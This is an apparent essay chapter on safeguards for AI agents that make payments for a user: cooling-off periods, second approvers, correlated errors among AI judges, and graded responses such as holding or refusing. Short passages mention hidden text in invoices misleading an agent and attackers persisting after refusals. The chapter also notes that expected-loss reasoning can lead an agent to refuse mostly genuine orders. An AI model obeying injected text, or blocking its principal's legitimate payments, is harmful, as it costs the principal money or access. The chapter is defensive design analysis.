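Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested whether a wait helps even when the tempting option is still immediate afterwards. They recruited 122 people online to do a set of dull tasks over two one-hour work periods. People who put tasks off to the second hour usually had to do more in total. One group chose how to divide the work right after reading the terms. Another read the same terms and waited an hour before choosing.

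The people who waited put 17% more tasks into the first hour than those who chose immediately. They did all the work at once in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for the other group. Mazur's formula predicts no difference, because both groups faced the same choice at the moment of choosing.

One further group waited an hour before learning the terms, and chose much as people who had not waited did. Another chose straight away how to divide work between two later periods, as someone planning ahead would, and this produced only 40% of the benefit. So the benefit seems to have come from spending an hour with the question in mind. In a similar laboratory experiment, where participants could not talk to anyone, the increase was 14%. The wait did not make them better at trick questions they had not seen beforehand, which suggests that they had thought about this particular choice rather than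 become more careful in general.

The researchers also tested a waiting period in a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for one bag of flour, plus another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon the day they received it, 25% cashed it in at the first opportunity, for a single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day.

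These were small choices by people who had not been angered or frightened, so the percentages are weak evidence about a £40,000 transfer at 2 a.m. The design lesson is more likely to apply. An agent that just replies "Your payment is pending" wastes most of the wait. It should tell the principal at the start how much she is sending, who will get it, what she will have left, when the money will go and how to cancel, so that she can consider the whole decision while she waits.

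### Waiting periods for handguns

The largest body of evidence on compulsory waits comes from American gun sales. Many states have at some time made buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used data from 1970 to 2014 to compare changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with changes elsewhere. It also examined a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998, which is valuable evidence because those states had not chosen the wait themselves.

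Using both methods, the researchers found that waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Gun suicides fell by 7–11% in the longer comparison and by 6% in the shorter one. The suicide result in the longer comparison did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state to follow its own trend.

Later work casts doubt on the homicide figure. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2023) studied six months in 2012 and 2013 when demand for guns jumped across the country. Sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchase, apparently because fewer people bought on impulse, and homicide rates there were 2% lower by comparison. UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* describes an analysis led by Griffin Edwards, which found that delays prevented suicides but not homicides.

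Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) estimated the effects of several kinds of gun law together in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*. Their best estimate was that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 1%, with a plausible range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, and gun suicides by 2%, with a range from a 9% fall to a 6% rise. They assumed from the start that no single law was likely to change deaths by more than about 20%. That assumption would shrink a large effect somewhat, but the 17% figure still lies outside their range.

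Two recent studies found clearer effects on suicide. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports a 2025 estimate by Arnold and Priestley that waits reduced gun suicides by about 5%. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) put the reduction at 12% and found that each extra day of waiting was associated with fewer deaths. But when states repealed their waits, suicides without guns rose by 12.6% and suicides with guns by only 4.5%. Repealing a rule about buying guns is unlikely to explain the larger rise in suicides without them, so something else was probably changing in those states. Waits probably prevent some gun suicides, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence on homicide is too mixed to rely on.

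These percentages also don't measure how often a wait would stop a harmful command. The laws delay only people who are buying a gun, while the death counts include deaths involving guns people already owned. Among the few buyers who intended harm and had to wait, the share who didn't go through with it could be far higher than 5%.

The laws had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, which suggests that some people who lived closer crossed the border to avoid the wait. A principal can avoid her agent's delay even more easily by paying through her bank's app. If she wants the delay to be effective, it should therefore be set on the account itself, so that it applies however the money is moved.

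### Prompts to reconsider a post

A prompt is milder than a wait because the user can dismiss it immediately. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment on Twitter, where all three researchers then worked. Software flagged replies that were probably offensive. Half of the 219,052 users who wrote one saw a prompt to review it before it was sent, and could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. The other half saw no prompt.

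Users sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Many revisions were minor, such as replacing letters in a swear word with asterisks. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 made the reply less offensive and 3 made it more offensive. So about 17% of prompts led to a cancellation or a milder reply. Over the six weeks, users who saw prompts sent 6% fewer offensive replies than users who didn't, and about as many replies in total.

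A question that takes three seconds and changes one message in six is well worth asking before an agent sends an angry email. But users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and fewer at each later one, much as users of coding agents grew careless about approvals. They also later deleted as many posts as users who had seen no prompt. Katsaros and colleagues had expected fewer deletions, reasoning that people delete what they regret. The prompt may have reduced offence without reducing regret, or deletions may be a poor measure of regret. Twitter also chose replies that would upset other people, whereas an agent looking for impulsive commands needs to find those that would upset the sender the next day.

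A prompt that people dismiss more than two-thirds of the time is far too weak to be the only protection for £40,000. If the principal is still furious, she will press "send", so the agent needs to impose an actual waiting period.

### Time-delay safes

Evidence on the other use of a delay, deterrence, comes from pharmacies. Robbers want to take opioids such as oxycodone and leave quickly. A time-delay safe stays locked for a set period after someone enters the right combination, and staff cannot override the delay.

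Ontario made these safes compulsory in March 2023. CP24's *Police say pharmacy robberies plummeted in Toronto* (2024) reports police figures of 49 pharmacy robberies in the city in 2021, 123 in 2022, 60 from January to about 10 April 2023, and 10 in the same period of 2024. The Alberta College of Pharmacy, the province's regulator, says that a similar rule in British Columbia in 2015 cut robberies by 94%. The US pharmacy chain CVS put the safes in 158 stores around Indianapolis in 2015 and told CBS News that robberies there fell by 70% within a year.

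None of these sources compares the pharmacies with similar ones that had no safes. Robberies in Toronto had recently more than doubled, so they might have fallen somewhat anyway, and police had also been urging pharmacies to install cameras and panic alarms. Some robbers may have moved on to other shops. Still, robberies fell sharply in several places, so the safes probably helped.

Publicizing a time delay is probably as important as the delay itself. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* explains that every store with such a safe displays prominent notices, so a robber knows before he walks in that he will have to wait. If a principal privately sets a one-day delay on payments, it may protect her money, but it cannot deter a burglar from threatening her, because he doesn't know about it. To deter him, a bank or agent company must apply the delay to nearly everyone,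 advertise it, and give customers no way to switch it off on the spot.

Even a well-known delay could make a robbery longer or more violent. When CBS News asked whether a robber might turn to violence instead of waiting, CVS did not answer directly. A small sum that the agent pays at once, like the £1,000 in the previous section, gives the robber a reason to leave. A violent partner can wait out any delay because he has no need to leave.

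### Rules already in use

Lawmakers and companies already impose or offer several kinds of wait, each with a gap that an agent's designer should know about.

| Rule | Wait | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK power to delay payments | Up to four business days before the payment | Impulsive orders with no fraudster involved |
| EU right of withdrawal | 14 days to undo a purchase | Transfers to private individuals or thieves |
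| Apple's Stolen Device Protection | One hour before a change to security settings | By default, threats made at the owner's home |
| Time-locked cryptocurrency wallet | Whatever the owner sets | Genuine emergencies |
| British online gambling limits | 24 hours before a limit rises | Bets with another company |

The UK power to delay payments dates from 30 October 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that a bank may use this power only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Those grounds need an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment is a reason to look further, but it is not suspicious for that reason alone. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do. It must also pay any interest and charges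 the delay directly causes her, but it need not cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. A buyer who lost a house because her deposit arrived late could not count on this rule for compensation.

The four days are a maximum, and the bank may hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide whether to pay. It may also use the time to talk the customer out of paying. Some firms had asked the regulator to confirm this, because a customer who trusts the fraudster may pay him through another bank if the first one simply refuses. Using the delay to talk to the customer is a good model for handling instructions based on a lie, since a principal who hears only the scammer's story for four days will still be deceived at the end.

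The EU's right of withdrawal gives consumers a cooling-off period after they buy. A consumer who buys something online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. She can therefore let her agent order a coat at midnight and decide whether to keep it once she has tried it on. Businesses bear much of the cost, and the law exempts goods that they could not easily resell, such as a suit cut to the buyer's measurements. An agent could choose sellers bound by the right and remind the principal before the 14 days run out.

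Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection in 2024 against thieves who watch someone enter a passcode and then take the phone. Anyone who wants to change the account password away from the owner's usual locations has to pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan. The delay protects the settings a thief could use to lock the owner out. An agent should likewise wait longest before accepting changes to its own rules, such as a new phone number for call-backs.

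Some cryptocurrency owners use a time lock, which makes the network reject any attempt to spend certain coins before a set date. In a more flexible design, called a vault, the owner announces a withdrawal and then waits. During the wait, a second key, stored elsewhere, can divert the coins to a safe address. Neither a robber nor the owner can shorten these delays, even if the owner needs the money that night for her father's operation.

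Under British rules for online gambling, when a customer lowers her deposit limit, the change takes effect as soon as the company can make it, but when she raises the limit, she has to wait 24 hours and then confirm that she still wants the increase. A principal should likewise be able to lengthen her own cooling-off period at once but have to wait before shortening or removing it. Otherwise she could switch it off at 2 a.m. and give the order a minute later.

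### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and he plugs their ears with wax. When he begs, the crew follow the earlier order.

Self-binding of this kind is the best reply to the charge that a cooling-off period is paternalistic. If the principal tells her agent on a calm afternoon to wait a night before sending anyone new more than £5,000, the wait is her own instruction. This reply fails if the company set the wait by default and she never noticed it, or if her husband set it for her. Such a wait may still be justified, but only by soft paternalism or the protection of other customers. A designer who wants to rely on her consent should ask her to choose the sum and the length of the wait when she sets up the agent,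 and remind her of the choice once a year.

Psychiatry has a stronger version of the cooling-off period. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that during manic episodes she spends all her money and refuses help until it is gone. While she is well, she can write an advance directive that describes the signs of an episode and asks her doctors to treat her even if she objects at the time. Legal systems differ on whether doctors may then override her objection.

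Somebody also has to decide when the directive applies, and relatives who want control of the principal's money could call any burst of high spirits an episode. A cooling-off period largely avoids this problem, because an order for more than £5,000 triggers it and nobody has to diagnose her. It also restricts her less, since she only has to wait before deciding, whereas Ulysses's crew overrule him completely.

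### When the later self has better reasons

Ulysses is an easy case because he is right about the Sirens beforehand and learns nothing from their song that should change his mind. Derek Parfit described a harder case, in which a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, but in middle age he does ask her.

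If his ideals have faded, his wife may feel she owes more to the young man she made the promise to. But if he has learned that a corrupt official will seize the land from the peasants within a year, the older man has the better reasons, and the promise makes her act on what a less informed person wanted. People change their minds because they learn things as well as because their resolve weakens, and an observer often cannot tell which has happened. A psychiatric patient who now refuses a drug she requested in her directive may be refusing because she is ill or because she remembers what it did to her last time.

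The objection has less force against a delay than against a directive. Suppose the principal makes her rule on Tuesday, orders the £40,000 payment at 2 a.m. on Saturday and reviews it at ten that morning. By then she knows everything she knew on Tuesday and at 2 a.m., except what the feeling was like, and she is free to go ahead. The delay has only postponed her decision by eight hours. But if the chance to pay expired at six, she can no longer choose to pay, even though she now has better reasons for her decision.

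A principal should always be able to abolish the cooling-off rule, but she should have to wait out the delay once before the change takes effect. The agent should not judge whether her reasons are good enough. If a new fact let her skip the wait, scammers could get around the rule, because they work by supplying such facts. She also shouldn't need a new fact to abolish the rule, since she may simply decide that she no longer wants this protection.

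### Length, exceptions and who may shorten the wait

A rough calculation shows how long a cooling-off period should be to guard against impulsive orders. Suppose 0.5% of a principal's £40,000 payment orders are impulsive, and each would cost her the whole sum. The expected loss is then £200 per order. Suppose also that half of the remaining impulses pass every four hours, and that she cancels the payment once the impulse has passed. About 16% of impulses pass in the first hour, so waiting that hour saves £32 per order on average. After 16 hours only a sixteenth of the impulses remain, so waiting another hour saves £2. If waiting costs her £2 an hour when the order is genuine, the best length is about 16 hours.

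With the same numbers, the first hour saves only 32p on a £400 order, so the agent should not wait. It should not delay the £40,000 payment either if she is close to a deadline and each hour costs her £100. The four hours are a guess, because nobody has measured how quickly the wish to make a rash payment fades, but the best wait is not very sensitive to that figure. If impulses took twice as long to fade, the best wait would be about 25 hours. A night and part of the following day is therefore a sensible starting point for most large payments, and the designer can adjust it by recording how long principals take to cancel orders.

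The right cooling-off period against a coercer depends on how long he can stay with the principal, probably less than a day for a robber. Against a scam, it depends on how long someone needs to find out who owns the receiving account and to speak to the principal while the scammer is off the line. Waiting longer than that adds little, since a romance scammer who has written to the principal for three months, for example, can easily continue for another week.

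She should choose the exceptions when she makes the rule. The obvious ones are payments to payees whose details she has already confirmed, payments she scheduled days earlier, and small sums up to a weekly total. She can also arrange an exception for a particular day. If she expects to complete on a house on Friday, she can tell the agent on Monday to allow up to £40,000 to go to her solicitor on Friday without a wait. The four days between that instruction and Friday's instruction to pay serve as the cooling-off period, so the purchase isn't delayed. A principal who fears she may have to leave home suddenly can keep enough money for a few weeks in an account with no delay.

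Unforeseen emergencies still raise the question of who may shorten a wait. The principal should not be able to do it alone from the phone that carried the order, because a robber could force her to, or she could do it on impulse. The agent should not do it on its own judgement either, because anyone who could persuade it to make an exception could get round the delay. The principal might name someone who can release a payment early, and the agent should then contact that person over an independent channel. Or she might decide, as with the pharmacy safes, that nobody can. That gives the best protection against robbery, because a robber gains nothing by hurting her, but it suits savings better than the account she uses for everyday spending.

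The power to lengthen a cooling-off period also needs a limit. If anyone holding a user's phone could immediately impose a year-long delay, a thief could lock her out of her savings from spite, and a controlling husband could do it to keep her from leaving. An increase of up to a few days can take effect at once. A longer one should take effect only after the agent has confirmed it with her over an independent channel.

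## Requiring a second person's approval

Naming somebody who can release a payment early gives a second person some say over the principal's money. A two-person rule gives them more, because no payment is sent until two authorised people approve it. It can also be quicker than a cooling-off period, since the wait ends when the second person answers.

The rule protects against a failure in one person. When the principal is an organisation, that failure could also be bribery, since an employee could be paid to approve the use of money that isn't her own.

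| The first person is | Why a second person may help | How both can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Coerced | A robber has to reach two people | They are in the same house |
| Bribed | A thief has to find a second taker, who may report him | They share the money |
| Deceived | The second person hasn't heard the lie | The first person passes it on |
| Impulsive | The second person is calm | Both are furious with the same relative |
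| Mistaken | Fresh eyes may catch the error | Both read the same wrong invoice |

To avoid the failures in the last column, the second approver needs information that did not come through the first, an independent channel for her answer, and enough time to look at the order. She also needs real power to refuse, meaning her refusal stops the payment and nobody can punish her for it. A junior accountant whose chief executive is shouting for a signature does not have that power in practice, even if the rules grant it.

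### How often both approvers miss

Suppose two approvers each miss 10% of bad orders. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad orders, and a third approver would cut that to 0.1%.

Now suppose that in 5% of bad orders something fools both approvers at once, such as a forged invoice that each of them reads. Each approver still misses 10% overall, so on the remaining 95% of orders each must miss a share *q*, where 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10. That makes *q* about 5.3%. The share that both miss happens to be the same:

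0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

This is more than five times the independent rate, and almost all of it comes from the forgery. A third approver who reads the same invoice would reduce it only to 5.0%, so the firm would do better to give one of the first two a different source of information.

Approvers also block some good orders, either by wrongly refusing them or by being unreachable. The next table uses an assumed rate of 5% per approver.

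| Rule | Bad orders approved if misses are independent | Bad orders approved with the shared cause | Good orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

Letting any two of three people approve an order prevents most blocked payments, and it lets through few extra bad orders when the approvers' mistakes mostly have a shared cause. But a fraudster who can choose which two people to ask will avoid the careful one, so the payment system should choose the two approvers.

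### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then. The wallet they emptied required signatures from at least three people. Rivas, Santos and Sanz reconstructed the theft for the security company NCC Group in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025).

Bybit's staff approved transfers through a website that belonged to another company, Safe{Wallet}. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers tricked one of that company's developers, took over his computer and stole temporary login keys to its cloud account. They then changed the website's code in a way that affected only Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the code swapped in a different transaction just before the signature and restored the original details afterwards,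 so the next signer saw the same routine transfer. The transaction they had all actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

The signers could have checked the transaction on a separate device, the hardware wallet that held each person's key. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they signed without verifying the full details there. But even a careful signer might have missed the change. Rivas and his colleagues show that the real and false transactions would have appeared on such a device as similar strings of barely readable data, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January.

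Bybit had several approvers with several keys, but they all relied on one website to see what they were approving. Rivas and colleagues suggest hardware wallets that show transactions in readable form, a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers, and an internal service that checks each signed transaction against fixed rules. That service would have been a more independent approver than a fourth employee, because it would have checked the transaction itself without relying on the website's description.

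### Launching American nuclear weapons

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and he needs no one else's approval, but it takes two people to launch a missile. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the sequence. The president identifies himself to a command centre with a code from a card, which confirms his identity but not his reasons or state of mind. The centre turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. At the missile sites, crews of two officers compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe and turn their launch keys together.

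These steps protect well against a forged order or a rogue officer but offer little protection against a reckless order from the real president. Five crews share control of 50 missiles, and the votes of any two crews will launch them. If each crew had a 50% chance of refusing, the launch would still go ahead 81% of the time. The crews also cannot judge whether the order is lawful or wise, because they have too little time, no independent information and almost no information about why the president gave it. They also lack any real power to refuse.

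The system for detecting an enemy attack comes closer to meeting the conditions. It compares data from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from ground radars, which track the missile in flight. Because the two work on different physical principles, a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. But the radars may not detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch, and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. He could therefore act on the satellite data alone.

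### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to join a missile crew. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Richard Nixon was then president and deeply depressed about Watergate. Hering assumed some check existed and wanted to know what it was. He told Radiolab (2017) that the instructor asked him to put the question in writing.

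The Air Force removed Hering from the course. He argued at a hearing that his oath allowed him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to know how to recognise one. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". He answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). After two years of appeals he had to leave the service. He drove long-distance lorries, then became a counsellor for the Salvation Army and volunteered on a suicide helpline. Decades later he told Slate that he would ask the question again.

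Slate condenses his question to "Who authenticates the authenticator?" The codes he was learning to compare could establish only where an order came from.

At least two senior officials have since tried to fill the gap informally. In 1974 Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a presidential launch order. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, gave similar advice near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would not have been obliged to follow either man's instruction, and that neither man could necessarily have stopped a launch he heard about.

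### For and against a second vote

The argument for a second vote is that one person can be ill, drunk, misinformed or enraged, and nobody can recall a missile. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. One bill introduced in 2025 would require Congress to approve first strikes, and another would require the defence secretary to certify that a first-strike order was valid and lawful. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed adding the attorney general, with an exception when the country is under attack.

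Knight-Boyle objects that the second official might be dead or out of reach, or might disagree with the president while missiles were on their way, and that an unelected official would gain a veto over an elected commander-in-chief. Knight-Boyle also considers the defence secretary, the usual candidate, a weak check because the president appoints him. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* complicates the case for reform by pointing out that sole authority began as a safeguard. President Truman introduced it after the Second World War to restrain his generals.

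Others believe the armed forces already provide a second check. Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, argues that the public can rely on their integrity. Robert Kehler, who once led the command that runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that senior officers would question an unexpected order and would have to refuse an illegal one. But according to the Congressional Research Service, military leaders must transmit and carry out the president's order once they have given their advice. The duty to refuse covers only unlawful orders, and in wartime a disastrous order may well be lawful. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, trusts the system to stop a president who "went crazy" in peacetime but concedes that it offers little protection against an erratic one in wartime.

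The objections about time and availability are strong for retaliation, where a missed call could mean no response at all, but much weaker for a first strike, when the president can usually wait an hour. Dumbacher also considers limits on first strikes more achievable than limits on retaliation. There is still the problem of who should hold the second vote, and in a crisis officials might disagree about whether an attack had begun. Knight-Boyle doubts that anyone has yet designed a better system than sole authority, and concludes that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the risk.

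Payments are an easier case, because a £40,000 transfer rarely has to leave within ten minutes and a firm can name several people to approve it. But a payment system can still have the weakness that Hering found. If an agent's order passes through three systems that each only confirm the principal's login, nobody has reviewed the decision itself.

### When extra checkers take less care

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his three reasons.

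The first is that an added part can make the others fail. Each extra engine on an airliner can keep it flying if the rest fail, but can also catch fire and destroy the rest. Extra guards similarly increase the chance that one of them is working for the attackers. The second is "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect somebody else to do the work. The third is that a backup encourages people to take more risk. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when a colleague reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

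In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody has data on how strong these effects are and that the result depends on how they are assumed to add up. If each extra guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force never becomes useless.

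Sagan's and Bunn's versions differ less about the effect of a second guard than about the effect of a sixth. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, a single guard stops 75% of attacks, while two guards stop 84% in Sagan's version and 87% in Bunn's. A third guard slightly reduces protection in Sagan's version and improves it in Bunn's. So even on Sagan's pessimistic assumption, shirking alone is no reason to avoid a second approver, though it might be a reason to avoid a third. Bunn also notes that a larger guard force makes it possible to keep two people present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe.

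Experiments suggest that shirking depends on whether the second person can see the first person's work. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search images for rare targets, as a radiologist searches for tumours. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the second person searching after the first. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors when they could see what the first had marked, but showed no sign of slacking when they could not. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

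In hospitals, a second check can easily become a formality. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital. Its rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks took more than six minutes each and were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because they had a reason to look closely. "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today," said a nurse in another hospital study, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, explaining why she didn't repeat the whole process for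 a familiar dose.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before seeing her colleague's check. An agent should enforce the same sequence by showing the second approver the order and the evidence, but hiding the first approver's decision until the second has answered.

### Dual approval in a firm

Many firms have one employee enter a large payment and another release it. This stops a lone thief and catches many typing errors, but it doesn't necessarily stop a fraud that begins outside the firm. If the Arup employee who saw his colleagues' faces on a video call had invited a second approver to join it, the second approver would have seen the same fakes. She would have needed to call the chief financial officer back herself.

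An agent can weaken dual approval without anyone changing the rules. Suppose two employees used to open each invoice, and an agent now reads the invoices and gives both employees a summary. The firm still collects two approvals, but a single misreading, or a line of hidden text in an invoice, can mislead both employees. One approver should therefore work from the agent's summary and the other from the original invoice and the firm's list of supplier accounts.

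The second approver should also not report to the person who asked for the payment, because criminals who pose as a chief executive rely on employees being reluctant to question the boss. Knight-Boyle makes the same objection to giving the defence secretary the second vote. The firm should also require two approvals to change the list of approvers or the sum above which the rule applies. Otherwise one corrupt manager could appoint a friend as the second approver and get payments approved without breaking the rule.

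### A second AI model as approver

A firm might use another AI model as the second approver, since it would answer in seconds at any hour. It would be less useful if it made mistakes on the same orders as the first model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the second model less likely to catch those that remain.

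Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is *φ*, then *k* judges are worth about this many independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

In the main test *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. By the same measure, human judges were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions. Newer models outperform the ones tested, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so the percentages do not carry over to payments. But the result is still a reason not to treat a unanimous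 panel as near-certain.

Buying the second model from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models' individual error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the joint rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

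In one of their tests, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. For two approvers that each miss 10% of bad orders, that difference would lower the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Using the same family but halving the second model's miss rate would lower it to 2.9%. In the actual results, mixing families made no consistent difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. A designer should therefore choose the second model mainly for its accuracy.

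With more than two models, correlations between pairs can also make shared failures look rarer than they are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended problems in mathematics, coding and science, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as those correlations implied. It is safer to count directly how often all the approvers pass the same bad order.

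Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The designer asks each model about two opposite claims, such as "this account matches the supplier's registered account" and "this account does not match it". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, which are more dangerous because the answers look sensible.

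These experiments gave every model the same material to judge, but a payment system doesn't have to. If the first agent reads a supplier's email and proposes a payment, the second model should receive only the payee, amount and account number, and look up the supplier's account in the firm's own records. Text hidden in the email then has almost no way to reach the second model. The two models also shouldn't discuss the order, because the attackers in Smith and colleagues' tests could keep arguing after a refusal. Where the check is a simple comparison of account numbers, ordinary software is a better approver than any model because nobody can persuade it to change its answer.

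### Private individuals

A private principal has no finance department, so the obvious second approver is someone who lives with her, such as her husband or grown-up son, who knows her and can answer at 2 a.m. But that person may also be coercing her. If so, their approval gives her no extra protection, and their power to refuse could stop her from moving her savings on the night she leaves.

An agent should never appoint a second approver by default, least of all the other holder of a joint account or the person who set the agent up. It should ask the principal in private whom she wants, and accept "nobody" as an answer. The best choice is somebody who lives elsewhere and stands to gain nothing from the principal's money. A robber cannot threaten a sister in another city, and a sister who won't inherit has no reason to keep the savings intact. The principal should be able to remove her approver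 without that person's consent, but the removal should take effect only after a wait, since a scammer would otherwise start by asking for it.

A firm can give its employees a veto because the money belongs to the firm, but a sister with a permanent veto over the principal's own savings could block a gift to a church merely because she dislikes the church. For most individuals, the second person should therefore only be able to delay a payment. If the sister objects, the agent might hold the payment for two days, after which the principal can confirm it alone. That is long enough to frustrate most robbers and to discuss a suspected scam properly. Someone who fears her own impulses, such as a gambler, can choose in advance to give her sister a stronger veto over payments to betting sites.

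The sister also needs facts that don't come from the principal, because a scammer can coach his victim to mislead her family as well as her bank. The payment system should send the sister the payee's name and the amount directly, and she should ring the principal and talk to her alone before answering. The principal loses some privacy this way, which she can limit by applying the rule only to payments above £5,000. If she trusts nobody with that information, she could pay a solicitor to be the second approver. Failing that, she is safer with just a cooling-off period than with the wrong second approver.

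## Responding when doubt remains, and testing the procedure

An agent can run every check and still be unsure. The principal may not answer the call-back, may defend a payment that her sister objects to, or may sound well informed while repeating a scammer's story. The agent then has six responses, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Who must have authorised it | How the principal can override it |
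|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one specific question | A doubt large enough to be worth her time | Nobody, though she can limit the number of questions | She answers |
| State the concern | A fact that she may not know and can check | Nobody | She says "go ahead" |
| Offer a smaller or reversible version | A reason to think that part of the order can wait | The principal, by accepting the offer | She declines it |
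| Hold | A doubt above the threshold, and a check that somebody can finish in time | The principal at set-up, her bank's terms or the law | She confirms over an independent channel, or lets the time limit pass and confirms then |
| Refuse | Strong evidence that the order isn't hers or would harm others | The law, or a published rule that she accepted | She pays another way, or asks a person at the agent company to review the refusal |
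| Tell someone else | Strong evidence of serious harm that she can't prevent alone | The principal, who chose the person and what they may learn | She cancels the message before it goes, unless she has signalled duress |

Telling someone else comes last because she can't make her sister forget what the agent said, whereas after a refusal she can still pay through her bank's app. The agent doesn't have to try the responses in order. If she has entered a duress code, asking her a question is useless and voicing concern is dangerous, so the agent should go straight to the limits she arranged.

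The third response must remain an offer. If she tells the agent to send £40,000 and it sends £5,000 without asking, it has carried out an order nobody gave, and the seller may keep the £5,000 when the rest doesn't arrive.

An agent that chooses between the responses by expected loss alone can end up refusing orders that are probably genuine. Suppose that stating a concern prevents 30% of the loss from a bad £40,000 order and costs the principal £2 if the order is genuine. An overnight hold prevents 60% and costs £100, and a refusal prevents 90% and costs £2,000. With these invented figures, a hold has a lower expected loss than a stated concern once the chance of a bad order passes 0.8%, and a refusal has a lower expected loss than a hold once it passes 14%. The agent would start refusing orders when about six in seven of them were genuine.

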